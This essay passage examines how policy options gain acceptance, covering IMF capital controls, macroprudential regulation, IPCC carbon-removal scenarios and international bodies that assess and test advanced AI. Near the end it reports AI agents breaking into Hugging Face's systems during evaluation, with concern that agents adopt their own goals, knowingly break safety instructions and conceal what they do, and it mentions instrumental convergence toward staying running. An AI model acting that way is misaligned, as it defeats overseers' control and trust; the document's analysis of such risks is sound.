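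In 2012 the Fund adopted its "Institutional View". It accepted controls on inflows during a surge, and on outflows that threatened to cause a crisis, as long as governments did not use them to avoid other economic adjustments. It also acknowledged that full liberalisation does not suit every country at all times. The staff added this acceptance of controls to the old preference for free movement of capital, a method that Chwieroth (2014), in *Controlling capital*, calls layering. It helped them build a coalition of people who disagreed. He argues that such small changes can add up to a transformation.

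Under the 2022 revision, governments could restrict inflows before any surge if existing debts threatened stability. A company with assets worth 500 million pesos and a debt of $100 million is solvent at 4 pesos to the dollar, because it owes 400 million pesos. If the peso falls to 5.5 to the dollar, it owes 550 million and is insolvent. A government that sees many companies borrowing like this can now limit their dollar loans in a year without a surge and still be following the Fund's advice. Of all the steps since the 1980s, this revision looks most like learning. According to the IMF's *Review of The Institutional View* (2022), it drew on new research, a 2020 report by the Fund's own evaluators and the staff's experience with the 2012 rules.

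The revision kept most of the 2012 rules. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF capital control review a missed opportunity to support a just recovery* (2022) notes that the evaluators had also suggested longer-lasting use of controls, and it quotes Gallagher's complaint that the Fund still neglected outflows and the duties of the countries the money comes from. Several countries, including Australia, have been accused of using controls for social ends, such as steadying house prices. A government that cites financial stability is less open to this criticism than one that wants cheaper homes, even if the measure is the same. Breen points out that nobody knows whether the Fund follows its own framework consistently.

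### Groupthink at the IMF

In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund's staff had given no clear warning of the 2008 crisis, a different failure that helps explain how a subject can stay taboo for a decade. The evaluators partly blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group of similar people to consider a problem within one framework and never question its premises. Most of the staff were macroeconomists. They believed that markets would discipline banks and that a serious crisis in a rich country was unlikely.

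The evaluators found that missing data was a problem but not a core reason for the failure. The Fund's staff had figures on credit growth, household debt and how heavily banks were borrowing, but ignored or misread much of this data. They also deferred to the central banks of the largest economies, which employed many respected economists and had better access to bank records. The evaluators suggested that this might be "intellectual capture". The staff adopted the regulators' outlook without any lobbying by banks.

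Incentives discouraged dissent. Several senior staff members said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional forecast that turned out wrong. Teams felt freer to criticise smaller countries than to criticise the Fund's largest shareholders. One employee described the closing meetings with a large country as negotiations over language.

In a reply published with the evaluation, the IMF's staff made a good objection, calling groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" (IMF 2011). Most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also failed to foresee the crisis. The few whom the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, like the Fund's own staff. The staff agreed that the Fund should hire more varied people, but denied that the crisis proved the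 need for it. They also thought the evaluators had given too little weight to missing data, such as banks' exposures outside their balance sheets, and warned that a body that tries never to miss a crisis will raise more false alarms.

Raghuram Rajan, the Fund's own chief economist, was among those who saw the danger. In August 2005 he told a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could make a severe crisis more likely, but his colleagues did not follow up his concerns. He had the right training and one of the Fund's most senior posts, so admitting a dissenter is clearly not enough to change what a group takes seriously. His case supports the evaluators' argument about incentives and the staff's argument about diversity. A more varied staff might have backed him, but only if people expected to keep their careers.

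### Regulating the financial system as a whole

The 2008 crisis made another neglected idea, macroprudential regulation, respectable much faster. Supervisors had traditionally checked whether each bank was safe on its own. Macroprudential regulation aims to keep the whole financial system safe, because banks that look sound separately can bring one another down.

In a hypothetical system of ten banks, each holds bonds worth 100 and has capital of 8. A supervisor who examines any one of them will conclude that it can survive a 7% fall in bond prices. Prices then fall by 4%, which leaves each bank with bonds worth 96 and capital of 4. All ten sell bonds at once to reduce their risk, which pushes prices down another 5%. Each bank loses a further 4.8 and fails. A macroprudential regulator would have looked at what the banks held in common and might have required more capital while times were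 good. Other macroprudential tools include extra capital for the most interconnected institutions and limits on mortgages, such as the Irish central bank's cap on loans to first-time buyers of about four times their income.

Baker (2013), in *The New Political Economy of the Macroprudential Ideational Shift*, dates the shift to the six months from late 2008, when the regulatory networks based in Basel made macroprudential thinking, until then unpopular and marginal, their main way of understanding the crisis. Baker traces the idea's presence in official institutions to the 1970s, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel, had promoted it before the crash.

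The Basel Committee admitted Brazil, China, India and others in 2009, but the central bankers who pushed for macroprudential regulation were already insiders. Baker, in *The Bankers' Paradox*, calls the shift an "insiders' coup d'etat". It fits Haas's theory better than most cases in finance, because these officials shared a causal belief about credit booms and a policy based on it, and they gained influence when a shock left others uncertain.

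A crisis can justify a large and sudden change of opinion among people who had already heard of the macroprudential view. Suppose a supervisor gives that view a 10% chance of being right, and thinks a crash like that of 2008 is five times more likely if the view is right than if it is wrong. After the crash, she should raise her estimate to about 36%. If she thinks the crash is twenty times more likely, she should raise it to 69%. But a crisis alone is less likely to produce near-unanimity within six months.

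Central banks' self-interest may have helped macroprudential regulation succeed, since Baker describes it as a project that they designed and that empowered them. The crash was also consistent with the view that banks had grown too large and should be broken up, or that finance needed a different social purpose, but these interpretations were less successful. Baker (2015), in *Varieties of Economic Crisis, Varieties of Ideational Change*, adds that advocates of a new idea depend on the most visible symptoms of a crisis and on the institutions that make policy in the field. Central bankers were well placed on both counts.

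Scholars also disagree about how much the macroprudential turn changed. According to ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance*, some call it rhetoric or symbolic politics, one argues that the power of finance stripped it of force, and Baker sees a real change of thinking that still lacked tools. The Irish mortgage limits are hard to dismiss as rhetoric, since they constrain borrowers every day. But the rules came slowly. G20 leaders endorsed an overhaul of financial regulation in 2009, and two years later the IMF still thought it too early to write principles of good practice.

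### How carbon removal became a normal option

Large-scale carbon removal became a normal option in climate policy before anyone had tried it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988, assesses published research for governments. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how the IPCC's choice of scenarios helped make carbon removal on that scale look feasible.

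The technology is bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, a power station burns them, and its operator captures the gas and buries it. If all this works, the process removes carbon from the air and produces energy.

For its 2000 scenarios, the panel imagined different paths for population, industry and trade, left out climate policy, and worked out the resulting emissions. In 2006 it decided to assess scenarios but no longer write them, and asked the research teams that model the economy and energy use together to produce the next set. The new method started with a fixed amount of extra heat that the atmosphere would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre, and modellers then looked for ways to reach that amount.

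Experts who met in 2007 disagreed about whether the lowest path should be 2.9 or 2.6 watts. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 path, so it hardly represented the literature, and its own creators doubted that it was technically feasible. Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others replied that leaving it out would itself be prescriptive, because governments would never see that future assessed. A committee examined the path's assumptions, logic and calculations, and other modelling teams reproduced it. Every version relied on BECCS. The committee recommended the path, although it warned that the assumptions about technology and institutions would be "very challenging to achieve".

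To pass the new tests, a path therefore had to be technically sound and reproducible by other teams, but it no longer had to be one that a society would plausibly follow, as it did in the older scenarios. Beck and Mahony suspect that BECCS would have failed the older test.

Cost-minimising models tend to favour removal because they discount future costs:

cost in today's money = future cost ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

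Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 now and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the later removal costs about $17 in today's money, so waiting is cheaper in the model. At 1% it costs about $122, so cutting emissions now is cheaper. Economists can say what follows from each rate, but the choice of rate depends partly on how much weight the living should give to people not yet born. Beck and Mahony cite research showing that paths that emit too much now and clean up later shift the burden to future generations and reduce the demands on today's high emitters.

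The 2.6 path seemed to show that the world could still keep warming below 2°C, which informed the 2015 Paris Agreement. Once negotiators had adopted the target, they needed the carbon removal technology that made it look reachable. Europe's science academies meanwhile judged the expected contribution of carbon removal to be optimistic given current knowledge. Governments have since moved on to more practical questions. According to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*, the panel planned a 2027 report on carbon removal methods. An agreed way to count removals will make it easier for countries to include them in national plans.

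### What moved each option

| Option | Evidence | People | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital controls | The Asian crisis, then research that fitted some controls into standard economics | A few IMF officials, and emerging economies with more weight than before | Surges of money after 2008 | Acceptance in stages, mainly for inflows |
| Regulation of the whole financial system | Ideas that specialists had developed since the 1970s, and the crash itself | Mostly the same central bankers | The 2008 crisis | A new consensus within six months, with rules following slowly |
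| Large-scale carbon removal | Model runs that other teams could reproduce, but no large-scale trial | Modelling teams that took over the writing of scenarios | Political demand for a low-emission path, then the Paris target | A place in most paths to 2°C |

Good evidence was not enough in either financial case. Specialists had the macroprudential argument for decades, and the IMF had the lesson of the Asian crisis for ten years, before most officials would seriously discuss either option. Carbon removal, by contrast, gained acceptance although evidence from the field had barely changed. The timing in finance suggests that change depended on a crisis that made the old position hard to defend and on insiders who already had an alternative ready.

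Membership had more influence over which alternative won. Central bankers chose a reform that central banks would run, economists accepted the controls that their own theory could justify, and modellers found the solution whose cost they could estimate with their models. Baker's proposal to bring in labour ministries and dissenting academics therefore makes sense, but mainly as preparation for a crisis. New members who join after a crisis has begun will probably find the alternatives already drafted, and Rajan's experience suggests that those who join earlier will also need protection.

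All three options eventually became acceptable policy, so these cases cannot show how many good ideas never did. Controls on outflows offer a partial comparison, because the same IMF staff and board have been slower to accept them than controls on inflows. If outflow controls work less well, learning from evidence would explain the difference. If the evidence for the two is about equally strong, the preferences of the people deciding are a better explanation.

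The IMF could provide a cleaner test because it often moves its economists between countries. Researchers could track whether the Fund's advice on controls changes with these moves. If the advice to a country changed whenever a new economist took over, while its economy stayed the same, membership would matter a great deal. If successive economists gave the same advice until new research appeared, and then all changed it at about the same time, learning would be the more likely cause. Internal drafts would show whether the economists had changed their minds or only followed new instructions from their superiors.

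### How the climate panel chooses authors and approves its summary

The climate panel tries to separate evidence from membership by giving scientists and governments different tasks. Its three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. A report goes through four main stages.

1. Scientists draft an outline, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and accredited observer organisations nominate authors. The leaders of each working group, scientists whom the governments have elected, choose among the nominees. They have to seek a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and old hands. For the sixth assessment they chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
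3. The authors, who are unpaid, assess the published research and write the chapters. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.
4. Government delegates meet the authors to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A sentence goes up on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the chair moves on when nobody objects any longer. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments then accept the full report without editing it.

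Governments therefore have little control over the findings but a good deal over which ones busy people will read. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut a summary's figures on emissions by country income group, but the material stayed in the underlying report. David Victor, one of the scientists involved, complained that the panel's narrow focus hid who would win and lose from climate policy. In return for this power, governments find it harder to disown a summary their delegates approved.

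### Can a panel choose scenarios without steering policy?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Beck and Mahony date this formula to 1990. In its first two years, the IPCC had also assessed legal instruments and possible elements of a climate treaty, and had become the main forum for early negotiations. Scientists feared for their credibility, and developing countries, which had fewer scientists, feared losing influence if science and negotiation stayed so closely linked. The IPCC therefore stopped recommending policies, and a separate committee took over the negotiations. The UN AI Panel now works under a similar rule.

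The panel can be "not prescriptive", and mostly is, if that means never telling governments what to do. But it cannot avoid influencing them through its choice of scenarios. In 2007, the experts had no neutral option, because including the 2.6 path would suggest that a low target was within reach and excluding it would suggest the opposite.

The panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming shows how much depends on the selection. It illustrated four paths, which used BECCS to remove the following amounts of carbon dioxide by 2100.

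| Path | Removal by BECCS (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Much lower demand for energy | 0 |
| Broad shift to sustainable development | 151 |
| Social and technological change along historical lines | 414 |
| Heavy use of energy and resources | 1,191 |

A minister who saw only the last two would have accurate information but would conclude that BECCS was unavoidable and ask how to pay for it. The first is also accurate, and seeing it would give the minister reason to ask about insulation, transport and diet.

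The panel has a good defence. It did not judge whether any path was desirable, and each path describes only what would have to happen for the world to reach a given end point. Both policymakers and scientists had asked for a low path. Governments adopted the 2°C target, and the panel would have been of little use to them if it had refused to assess ways of meeting it. The modellers had also stated their main assumptions, though Beck and Mahony accept that such warnings often do not reach the people who use the results.

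The panel has also responded to criticism. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, one of its leaders, conceded that an earlier report had included carbon removal "not in a fully transparent way". For the 2018 report, the panel set out to assess whether carbon removal was feasible and what finance, institutions and behaviour it would require. It also worked to make the scenario data easier to obtain.

The weakest part of the defence is the claim to represent the literature. If four teams with similar models publish 90 of the 100 available paths, a faithful sample will mostly reflect how those four models work. Beck and Mahony note that models which rely on a carbon price have tended to sideline changes in behaviour and wider social change. Funding also affects which paths are available. An EU project, for example, paid for some of the runs that reproduced the 2.6 path. A panel that only samples existing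 paths therefore leaves the choice of options to whoever pays for the modelling.

They would like the panel to accept that its assessments affect politics, and to examine how each option would affect land, food supplies and human rights. It could also use a wider range of methods, including studies of particular places. These changes would make reports longer and probably more contentious. As a smaller step, the panel could publish its reasons for selecting each scenario and ask modellers for the kinds that are missing. It would still influence policy, but governments could see how and ask for something else.

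### How governments have treated the panel since 2025

Governments have recently fought over the panel's timetable and money more than over its scenarios. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped American officials from attending a planning meeting in Hangzhou, China. Climatewire's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key IPCC Climate Report Meeting* reported that the officials included Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions. The administration also halted that group's technical support unit. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel, the UN climate convention and dozens of other bodies.

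The remaining governments could not agree on when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Small island states, the least developed countries and many rich ones wanted them by 2028, when governments will next review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and others resisted, arguing that a rushed schedule would harm the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part. The sixth attempt since 2024 to agree on a schedule failed in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that the meeting overran, which made it difficult for small delegations to stay to the end.

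The concern about participation has some basis, since poorer countries have fewer scientists and officials to review thousands of pages. But oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia also gain if the evidence arrives after the review. Zambia thought the panel could meet the 2028 date if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave developing countries more support. A government that cared mainly about participation would have reason to accept those terms, so its response would help show how much the concern mattered.

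On December 4, 2026, governments agreed on the IPCC's budget for 2027, so work can continue on all the planned reports. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reported that they again postponed a decision on the timetable, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The panel depends entirely on voluntary contributions, which also pay for scientists and officials from developing countries to take part, so a dispute over money can affect who participates.

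The American withdrawal may eventually help researchers separate the effect of membership from that of evidence. American delegates took part in approving earlier summaries line by line. If they stay away next time, researchers can compare each summary with its underlying chapters to see whether delegates cut or soften different findings than before. New research would normally change the chapters too, so a change that appeared only in the summary would probably come from the governments approving it.

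## The networks and panels that already deal with advanced AI

The two main expert panels on AI, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, decide the content of their own reports, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. A network of government institutes also works on how to test AI models. None of the three can stop a company from training or releasing a model, but what they measure and report affects which policies ministers consider.

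### A network for testing AI models

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission statement* (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

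The network's members are public bodies that deal with one another directly, so it looks transgovernmental. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, is a doubtful case because Keohane and Nye's definition excludes officials closely guided by their ministers. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the network in line with his direction, to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The instruction is broad enough for American officials to settle technical questions freely with their counterparts, but they still work under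 political guidance.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, next to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The network took its present name, and Britain became its coordinator. In February 2026 it published a list of practices on which members agreed. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out eight:

1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they start.
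2. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should test a model at its best or under normal use, depending on the purpose.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. They should state how uncertain the results are, and design tests that tell them something about the world outside the test.
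8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

Most items on this list would apply to a laboratory in any field, which helps explain why ten members could agree on them. In Verdier's terms, this is close to pure coordination, because everyone gains if a test in Seoul is comparable with one in London, and nobody has to give up much.

The members also named five open questions, and some members have since written about them. The table is based on AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

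| Question left open in February 2026 | Members' answers by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | None listed |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | France: work out which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should they publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but not dangerous data or ways round safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
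| How should they test whole AI systems, not just models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments, and combine automatic and human grading |

The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* mentions another post by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, so AISI's list of members' writing may be incomplete.

The question about risk models matters most for policy. A risk model is a theory of how something evaluators measure could lead to harm. If an AI system solves 70% of the problems in a hacking test, a risk model would set out who might use that skill, against which hospitals or power grids, and what else the attacker would need. Without one, a minister knows that the system is good at hacking problems but can't tell whether to worry. Some participants in the San Diego talks pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, and many public tests do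 not. But if evaluators don't have to explain the link to harm, a government that wants to act on their results has to work it out itself.

### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is meant for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models). It covers tests that a computer can mark, often using another AI model.

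Evaluators first decide why they are testing and define what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then look for a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that actually measures it. A benchmark cannot separate the best models if they all score near the top, and its scores are misleading if the answers were in a model's training data.

The number of questions matters too. If each question is an independent trial, the usual size of the chance error in a score is:

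standard error = √(share right × share wrong ÷ number of questions)

If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 2,500 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point. If a second model scores 56%, the longer test leaves little doubt that it is better, but the shorter test is too imprecise to establish that.

The guidance also covers elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Suppose evaluators give a model 200 hacking tasks. It refuses 80, solves 60 and fails the rest, so it scores 30%. After they rewrite the instructions, it refuses only 10 and solves 110, so it scores 55%. The lower score may reflect what a casual user would get, but a government worried about determined attackers needs the higher one.

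The document does not cover red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards; propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way; or uplift studies, which compare what people can do with an AI system and without it, for instance with only an internet search. It also excludes agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, although much of its advice applies to them. A government would want an uplift study if it was worried that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and propensity and agentic evaluations if it was worried about a model escaping human control.

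The network has a reasonable explanation for what its guidance leaves out. New evaluators will probably run automated tests first, other organisations have already published advice on several of the omitted kinds of evaluation, and members plan to cover agents next. The guidance itself warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". The Basel Committee had a similar difficulty with interest rate risk in 1988.

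The most telling omission is how to interpret results, which the members gave as one example of shared work in 2024. An evaluator who follows every step will know that a model scored 55% and how far to trust the figure, but not whether that is a reason to delay the model's release.

None of the network's published aims, points of agreement or open questions concerns restricting the development of AI. The closest is the founding promise to suggest solutions to the risks and to guide "responsible development". This omission is not evidence that members rejected limits on development, since their institutes are mostly technical bodies without the power to impose any. Their tests could support such limits. But the network does not yet offer ministers shared advice on what level of danger is too high, only on how to measure it.

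The United States clearly influenced the guidance, but it is hard to tell how much of that influence came from its power. NIST wrote that the consensus of February 2026 reflected much of CAISI's own work, including a draft on automated benchmarks, and the July guidance builds on that draft more than on any other document. Verdier would expect the most powerful member to set the standard. But CAISI may also have had the most complete draft when the other members needed one. Their comments on the early versions would help show whether they wanted something different and gave way.

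### The missing word "safety"

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. It stresses that public trust helps people adopt AI. The announcement mentions safety only when giving the old name, and it does not mention risk. The official emphasis had moved from preventing harm towards measuring AI well enough for people to trust it.

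The published texts do not show who proposed the network's new name or whether anyone objected. Critics can infer that the network has given up on safety or that the United States insisted on the change, and the timing fits, because Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier in 2025. But testing had been a priority from the beginning, Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes, and the July guidance gives the danger of cyber misuse as one reason to run an evaluation. The removal of interpretation as a topic is better evidence of a retreat than the new name, but it is still weak evidence because it comes from one document on one type of test.

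The word "safety" may also have hidden disagreement. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words tend to appear within 15 words of "safety" in official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. Their score is 0 if two words appear together only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together. The highest-scoring word was "health" (0.52) in the European texts, "robustness" (0.38) in the American ones and "stability" (0.24) in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of society's infrastructure.

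Some of this may just be idiom. "Health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The American texts also include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Still, if officials mean different things by "safety", they can all sign a network's promise to advance it without agreeing on much. They are less likely to misunderstand a narrower promise, such as one to report standard errors.

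### Two panels of experts

The older of the two panels grew out of Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments commissioned a report on the science of AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

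The UN AI Panel has a wider membership and a broader subject. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that the UN's digital office and two UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. They come from 37 countries, and about half are women. The co-chairs are Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

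The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They found that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, that a few companies and countries controlled its development, and that nobody had a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act before the evidence is good or wait for it and perhaps act too late.

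Agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Bengio leads both, and the UN report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Agreement among supervisors who share one model of losses is weaker evidence for the same reason. But the UN panel did more than repeat the earlier work. Its members come from many more fields, and much of its report concerns languages, children, jobs and farming.

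In September the panel issued its first short brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two readings of the incident. The immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which would make it a responsibility of governments as well as companies.

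### What a broad consensus lets through

The panel included only findings on which its members broadly agreed, The National reported. Ressa told journalists that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all the members agreed, according to a UN transcript. Under the report's own disclaimer, however, no member is expected to endorse every point.

Ressa was right that such a rule removes the most alarming claims, but it also removes the most reassuring ones. Suppose that 10 of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 20 put it at 10% and 10 put it at 40%, and that a statement needs the support of 36. All 40 can accept "at least 1%" and "at most 40%", but only 30 can accept "at least 10%", and only 30 can accept "at most 10%". The panel can therefore report only that the chance is between 1% and 40%. A minister who hears only the lower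 limit will think the panel leans towards alarm, and one who hears only the upper limit may think the opposite.

Like the climate panel, the UN AI Panel has to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. An Al Jazeera journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, and pointed out that the American government had just reinstated two models it had taken away. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences, and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the UN's Global Dialogue.

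The panel has not kept to this rule strictly. Its report argues against banning children from generative AI, on the grounds that a ban would conflict with good uses in education and health and would not protect adults. It also argues that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that governments should regulate the systems that spread content instead of policing individual pieces of it. The argument against the ban is the clearest case of narrowing the range of acceptable policies. Evidence can show that some children benefit from AI tutors, but how much of that benefit a country should give up to protect other children is a question of values.

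The report lists instruments for governing AI, from binding laws to voluntary codes. The list does not include a pause or a cap on training, although a binding law could impose either. The panel left out this contested option and argued against another, without making a formal recommendation about them.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the panel's questions were political from the start, since someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk. He argues that the panel deplores the power of a few companies but wants AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which would require those companies to invest there. His objection resembles Kennedy's complaint about trade experts and the normal wage.

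The criticism is partly fair, since the report does encourage governments to attract private investment in computing. But it also discusses public funding, models that anyone can download and adapt, and coalitions of countries that pool their resources, and it warns that countries relying on foreign systems may lose control over standards and safeguards. McNeil's stronger point is that the panel takes the spread of AI as its starting point and mostly asks how to make it fairer. The report is therefore less useful to a government that would prefer to keep AI out of its schools than to one that wants to bring it in.

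### The American and Chinese positions

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the AI panel. It argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. *The Republic* reported that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel. Ukraine's narrower objection was to the Russian nominee's ties with state institutions. Two Americans nevertheless serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

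The American government opposed the panel on which every region has members, but it helped found the evaluation network and still uses it to promote American interests. This fits Verdier's account of how great powers choose between forums in finance. But the two bodies do different work, and a government could sincerely think that technical agencies should handle testing methods and that the UN should stay out.

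China's position is harder to establish. It did not vote against the panel or abstain, and two of the 40 members are Chinese. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the July report as independent, scientific and non-politicised, but its commentary is not government policy. The evaluation network is writing best practice without China, which is not a member. According to the UN panel, institutions in China produced 35 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025.

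### Regulators who could act

European data-protection authorities had legal powers over AI companies before either panel existed. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, and restored it about four weeks later after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training. In April the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set up a task force to share information on their ChatGPT investigations. In its interim report of May 2024, the task force rejected the defence that compliance was technically impossible.

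The board then issued an opinion on AI models in general in December 2024, at the Irish authority's request. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities have to check each case. A company may train on such data without asking for consent if it has a legitimate interest, needs the data, and does not override people's rights. If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can go as far as ordering it to delete the model.

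These regulators treated taking an AI product off the market as an ordinary measure because a law already gave them the power to do it and defined what counted as a violation. The evaluation network has no such power and no legal definition of a violation to apply. The board also has a basis in EU law and can settle disputes between authorities with binding decisions, which makes it more than a loose network.

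Regulators also set a limit that favoured the companies when they accepted that training without consent could be lawful. Their powers cover only personal data, so data-protection law would give them no reason to intervene if a model could help an attacker shut down a power station but its developer had respected everyone's privacy. The UN panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data-protection authorities, which found that human rights effectively guided them. Human rights are a good basis for judging surveillance or discrimination, but they do not cover many of the dangers the panel describes.

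### Do AI experts form an epistemic community?

In *From Pretoria to Brussels*, Sabbaghian and Singh apply the term "epistemic community" to the EU's expert group on AI, ethics bodies at UNESCO and national commissions, because their members share technical expertise and normative commitments. Those traits meet only part of Haas's definition, which also requires members to agree on causes, evidence and a policy aim.

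AI experts come closest to agreement on values. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But this statement is easy to accept, because people who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both agree with it.

Field found that the experts disagree about causes. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The doubters might worry more if they knew the argument, or they may not have read about it because they find the whole subject unconvincing.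 Field could test these explanations by explaining the idea to a random half of a new sample and then asking everyone the same questions.

The Hugging Face incident shows how experts might remain divided over whether AI is a tool or an agent, even after new evidence. Those who see it as a tool can blame weak cybersecurity, while those who see it as an agent can blame training that produced unwanted goals. Both would expect better security to stop break-ins, but they would disagree about whether well-secured agents would keep trying. Records of attempted attacks would therefore be more informative than a count of successful ones.

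Economists also disagree about AI, and Bengio told the journalists that this is usually because they picture its future differently. But the panel's own report cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement about growth remained even when experts assumed the same rate of progress in AI. They differed mainly over how labour markets would respond.

The third test is whether experts agree on what counts as evidence. Judging by the evaluation network's eight points, they seem to agree on automated tests, but agreement beyond that is patchy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, examines the divide between AI safety, which focuses mostly on dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and AI ethics, which pays more attention to harms such as discrimination. One interviewee said that the two fields had the same "mental structure" but different methods. Another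 said that people in AI safety did not yet accept studies of people as a necessary part of evaluation. This disagreement matters in practice because testing a model alone may miss some dangers. If a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself, for example, the danger depends on how he responds over weeks of conversation.

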